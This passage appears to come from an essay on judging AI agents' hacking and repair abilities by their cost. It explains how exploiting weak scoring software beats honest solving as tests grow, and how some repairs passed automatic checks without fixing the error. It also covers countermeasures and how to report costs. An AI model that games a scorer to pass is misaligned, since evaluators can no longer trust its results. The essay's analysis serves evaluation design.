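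Exploiting a weakness in the scoring is an unusually cheap shortcut because the same exploit can work for every task. Suppose a test has 100 tasks that cost $50 each to solve properly, or $5,000 in total. If it costs $500 to find a way to make the scoring software accept wrong answers, the shortcut is cheaper from the 11th task onward. Making the test ten times longer raises the cost of solving it properly to $50,000, while the shortcut still costs $500. Adding tasks therefore favours the shortcut, rather than the general solution as the cost argument assumes.

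Withholding the tasks doesn't prevent this shortcut either, because the same software usually scores the hidden tasks. Designers can make the shortcut harder to use by keeping the scoring software out of the agents' reach and reading records of what the agents did. Both measures add to the cost of running the test.

False successes also make an ability look cheaper than it is. Suppose 20 attempts at $50 each produce five real break-ins, so each success costs $200. If the software also accepts five false ones, the apparent cost falls to $100.

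A system can exploit weak scoring without trying to. Some of the rejected repairs in Zhang and colleagues' tests limited how often a program could repeat a step, which stopped it from running forever but left the underlying error in place. This was an easier way to pass the automatic check than correcting the error. DARPA's organizers made such repairs less likely to score by testing every repair against all teams' proofs, so a repair that stopped only one harmful input could fail on another.

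### Cost as the result

In security, cost is more useful as a reported result than as a guarantee that a system is general. The contest systems were specialized and the models that attacked Zero Energy and HAWK were general, but a reader can't tell this from their prices. The evidence that Mythos Preview is general comes from its work on unrelated tasks.

A successful attempt shows that a task can be done for the amount spent, though someone may find a cheaper way. A failed test is much less informative, because it shows only that a particular model, with particular tools, did not succeed within a particular budget. An evaluator who reports that a model "can't" break into a network should therefore say how much the model was allowed to spend.

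The most informative report would give success rates at several budgets, the total cost including failures, and the hours people spent guiding the model and checking its work. It would also describe the defences, because defenders can use the price of an attack to decide which defences to buy. If breaking into a network costs $50 when nobody is watching and $5,000 when a security team is, the team may be enough to protect data worth $1,000, but not data worth $100,000.
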